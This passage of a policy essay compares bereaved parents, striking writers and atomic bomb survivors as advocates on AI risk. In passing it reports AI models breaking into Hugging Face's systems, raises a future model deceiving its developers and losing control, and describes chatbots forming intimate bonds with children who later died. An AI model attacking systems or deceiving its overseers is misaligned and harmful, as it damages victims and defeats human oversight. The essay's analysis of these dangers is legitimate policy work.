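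Companies and lawmakers responded quickly. OpenAI announced parental controls a week after the Raines sued, and released them that September. In November, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. California passed a law requiring providers of companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind children every three hours that they are talking to a machine. People harmed by a violation can sue. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. OpenAI denies that it caused Adam's death.

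No other outside group has won so much on AI so quickly. The parents were blameless, the public knew their children's names and faces, and legislators of both parties wanted to support them. Their requests were also fairly easy to grant. On the day California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the chatbot law, he vetoed a stricter bill that could have kept children from using many companion chatbots at all.

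It is less clear that parents have the same standing on catastrophic risk. Garcia's loss gives her authority when she says that a chatbot should not form an intimate relationship with a child, but it gives her no special knowledge of whether a future model could deceive its developers. A company can also fix the problem she describes, with age checks and better crisis responses, and keep building more powerful models just as fast.

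The parents have evidence about how companies behave when they are in a hurry. The Raines allege that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into a week so that it could release GPT-4o before a Google announcement. If a court finds this true, it would be relevant to any promise to test a far more dangerous system. The harm the families have suffered probably gives them standing to speak only about the companies' conduct, so others have to make the case about the technology.

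Some of their allies already connect harm to children with self-improving AI. Meetali Jain, whose organisation Tech Justice Law has represented both Garcia and the Raines, signed the November 2026 statement on Anthropic. That statement is about self-improving AI and does not mention children.

### Workers and artists

In 2023, about 11,500 American film and television writers went on strike for 148 days, partly over AI. When their union, the Writers Guild of America, first asked for rules on AI, the studios offered annual meetings to discuss technology. Under the contract that ended the strike, AI cannot count as a writer, and studios cannot make writers use it and must tell them if any material the studios give them was generated by AI.

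The writers' grievance was real and easy to explain, but they won because studios needed their scripts. Tuvalu had a stronger grievance and nothing comparable to withhold. The writers' leverage was limited, because studios buy AI and do not build the most advanced models. Studios could therefore promise to restrict its use on their own productions without slowing its development. Writers will also lose this leverage if AI becomes good enough to replace them.

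Opponents can easily call the writers' case self-interested. The signers of the statement on Anthropic include Mary Rasenberger, who heads the Authors Guild, and the novelists Joanne Harris and Chuck Wendig. A year earlier, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Authors can be right about both the lawsuit and superintelligence, but a sceptic will suspect that their fear of superintelligence is partly about royalties.

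A fair licence fee or a good redundancy package might satisfy most artists and workers, so their grievances are a poor basis for a campaign against catastrophe. The islands also asked for money, and had less success with that demand than with any other, but no payment could make up for the loss of a nation.

### What the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had

The survivors of the atomic bombings of August 1945, known in Japan as hibakusha, are probably the best precedent for what AI campaigners need. They spent the following decades arguing about the future. They could describe what a nuclear war would be like because they had lived through a nuclear attack, and later bombs were the same kind of weapon, only far more powerful.

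Scientists could also study what had happened to the survivors and support their accounts with measurements. Researchers have followed about 120,000 people, most of them survivors, to find out how the risk of cancer rises with the dose of radiation.

| Group | Particular harm or danger | Part in causing it | Evidence behind the demand | Powerful allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists and company staff | The same as everyone's | Often large | Expert opinion, divided | Some legislators and company heads |
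| Religious leaders | The same as everyone's | None | Other people's | Praise from some officials, mockery from others |
| Bereaved families | A child's death | None | Records of the conversations | Legislators of both parties |
| Workers and artists | Lost income | Little | Contracts and pay | Unions |
| Atomic bomb survivors | Injury, illness and the loss of their families | None as individuals | Decades of medical research | Most states without nuclear weapons |

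Survivors of the atomic bombings, like the small island states, have changed the wording of international agreements more than the conduct of powerful states. In 2017, 122 governments voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and its preamble names the survivors, known as hibakusha. Their national organisation, Nihon Hidankyo, won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize. But none of the nuclear-armed states has joined the treaty, and neither has Japan. Warhead numbers have fallen from about 70,000 in the 1980s to around 12,000, mostly because Washington and Moscow agreed to cut them.

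AI has no survivors of this kind. The families have lost someone, but not to loss of control, the danger that safety researchers fear most. The models that broke into Hugging Face came closer to that danger, and *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) calls incidents like this a "warning shot". But the victims were companies, and nobody is known to have been hurt. Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf is perhaps the closest AI has to a survivor of lost control. The statement he signed in November was about Anthropic, though OpenAI's models had attacked his company.

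Human extinction would leave no witnesses, and nobody should hope for a smaller AI disaster that could produce some. Until such a disaster happens, people who warn about AI have to ask others to imagine the harm, whereas the hibakusha, the survivors of the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, could describe what they had lived through.

Religious leaders have helped the survivors reach a wider audience before. Pope Francis met survivors in Hiroshima in 2019 and called for an end to nuclear weapons. *Faith Leaders Collectively Raise Alarm as AI and Nuclear Weapons Systems Merge* (Letman, 2026) describes religious groups renewing their calls for disarmament as AI complicates the nuclear threat. Survivors can speak with full authority about AI's part in that threat, because they have already suffered the harm they fear.

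### What it costs to have no seat

Observers at a climate conference can watch the open sessions and sometimes speak if time remains after governments finish. They cannot object to a text the way the Marshall Islands did in Antalya. The same objection from a scientist or a bishop would have had no effect on the decision.

*Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a research project at the Geneva Graduate Institute by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues, surveyed and interviewed experts. They trusted researchers and civil society groups most and companies least, but thought the first two lacked the power to shape outcomes. Some of the experts may have been rating people like themselves. The project recommends giving civil society more say in setting standards, and suggests starting with easier subjects, such as incident reporting, that don't require anyone to reveal sensitive technical details.

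Governments can act on AI far more quickly than petitioners can. The superintelligence statement has 134,000 signatories but has not stopped any model. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks in the summer of 2026 to comply with American export controls.

Outsiders therefore need a government to take up their demands, and it will take up only those that suit it. The law students who wanted the International Court of Justice to rule on climate change needed Vanuatu to take up their proposal. The atomic bomb survivors could not rely on Japan, which is under American nuclear protection, so they depended on countries such as Austria and Mexico to start treaty talks in a forum where nuclear states had no veto. No government is known to have taken the proposed ban on superintelligence to the UN.
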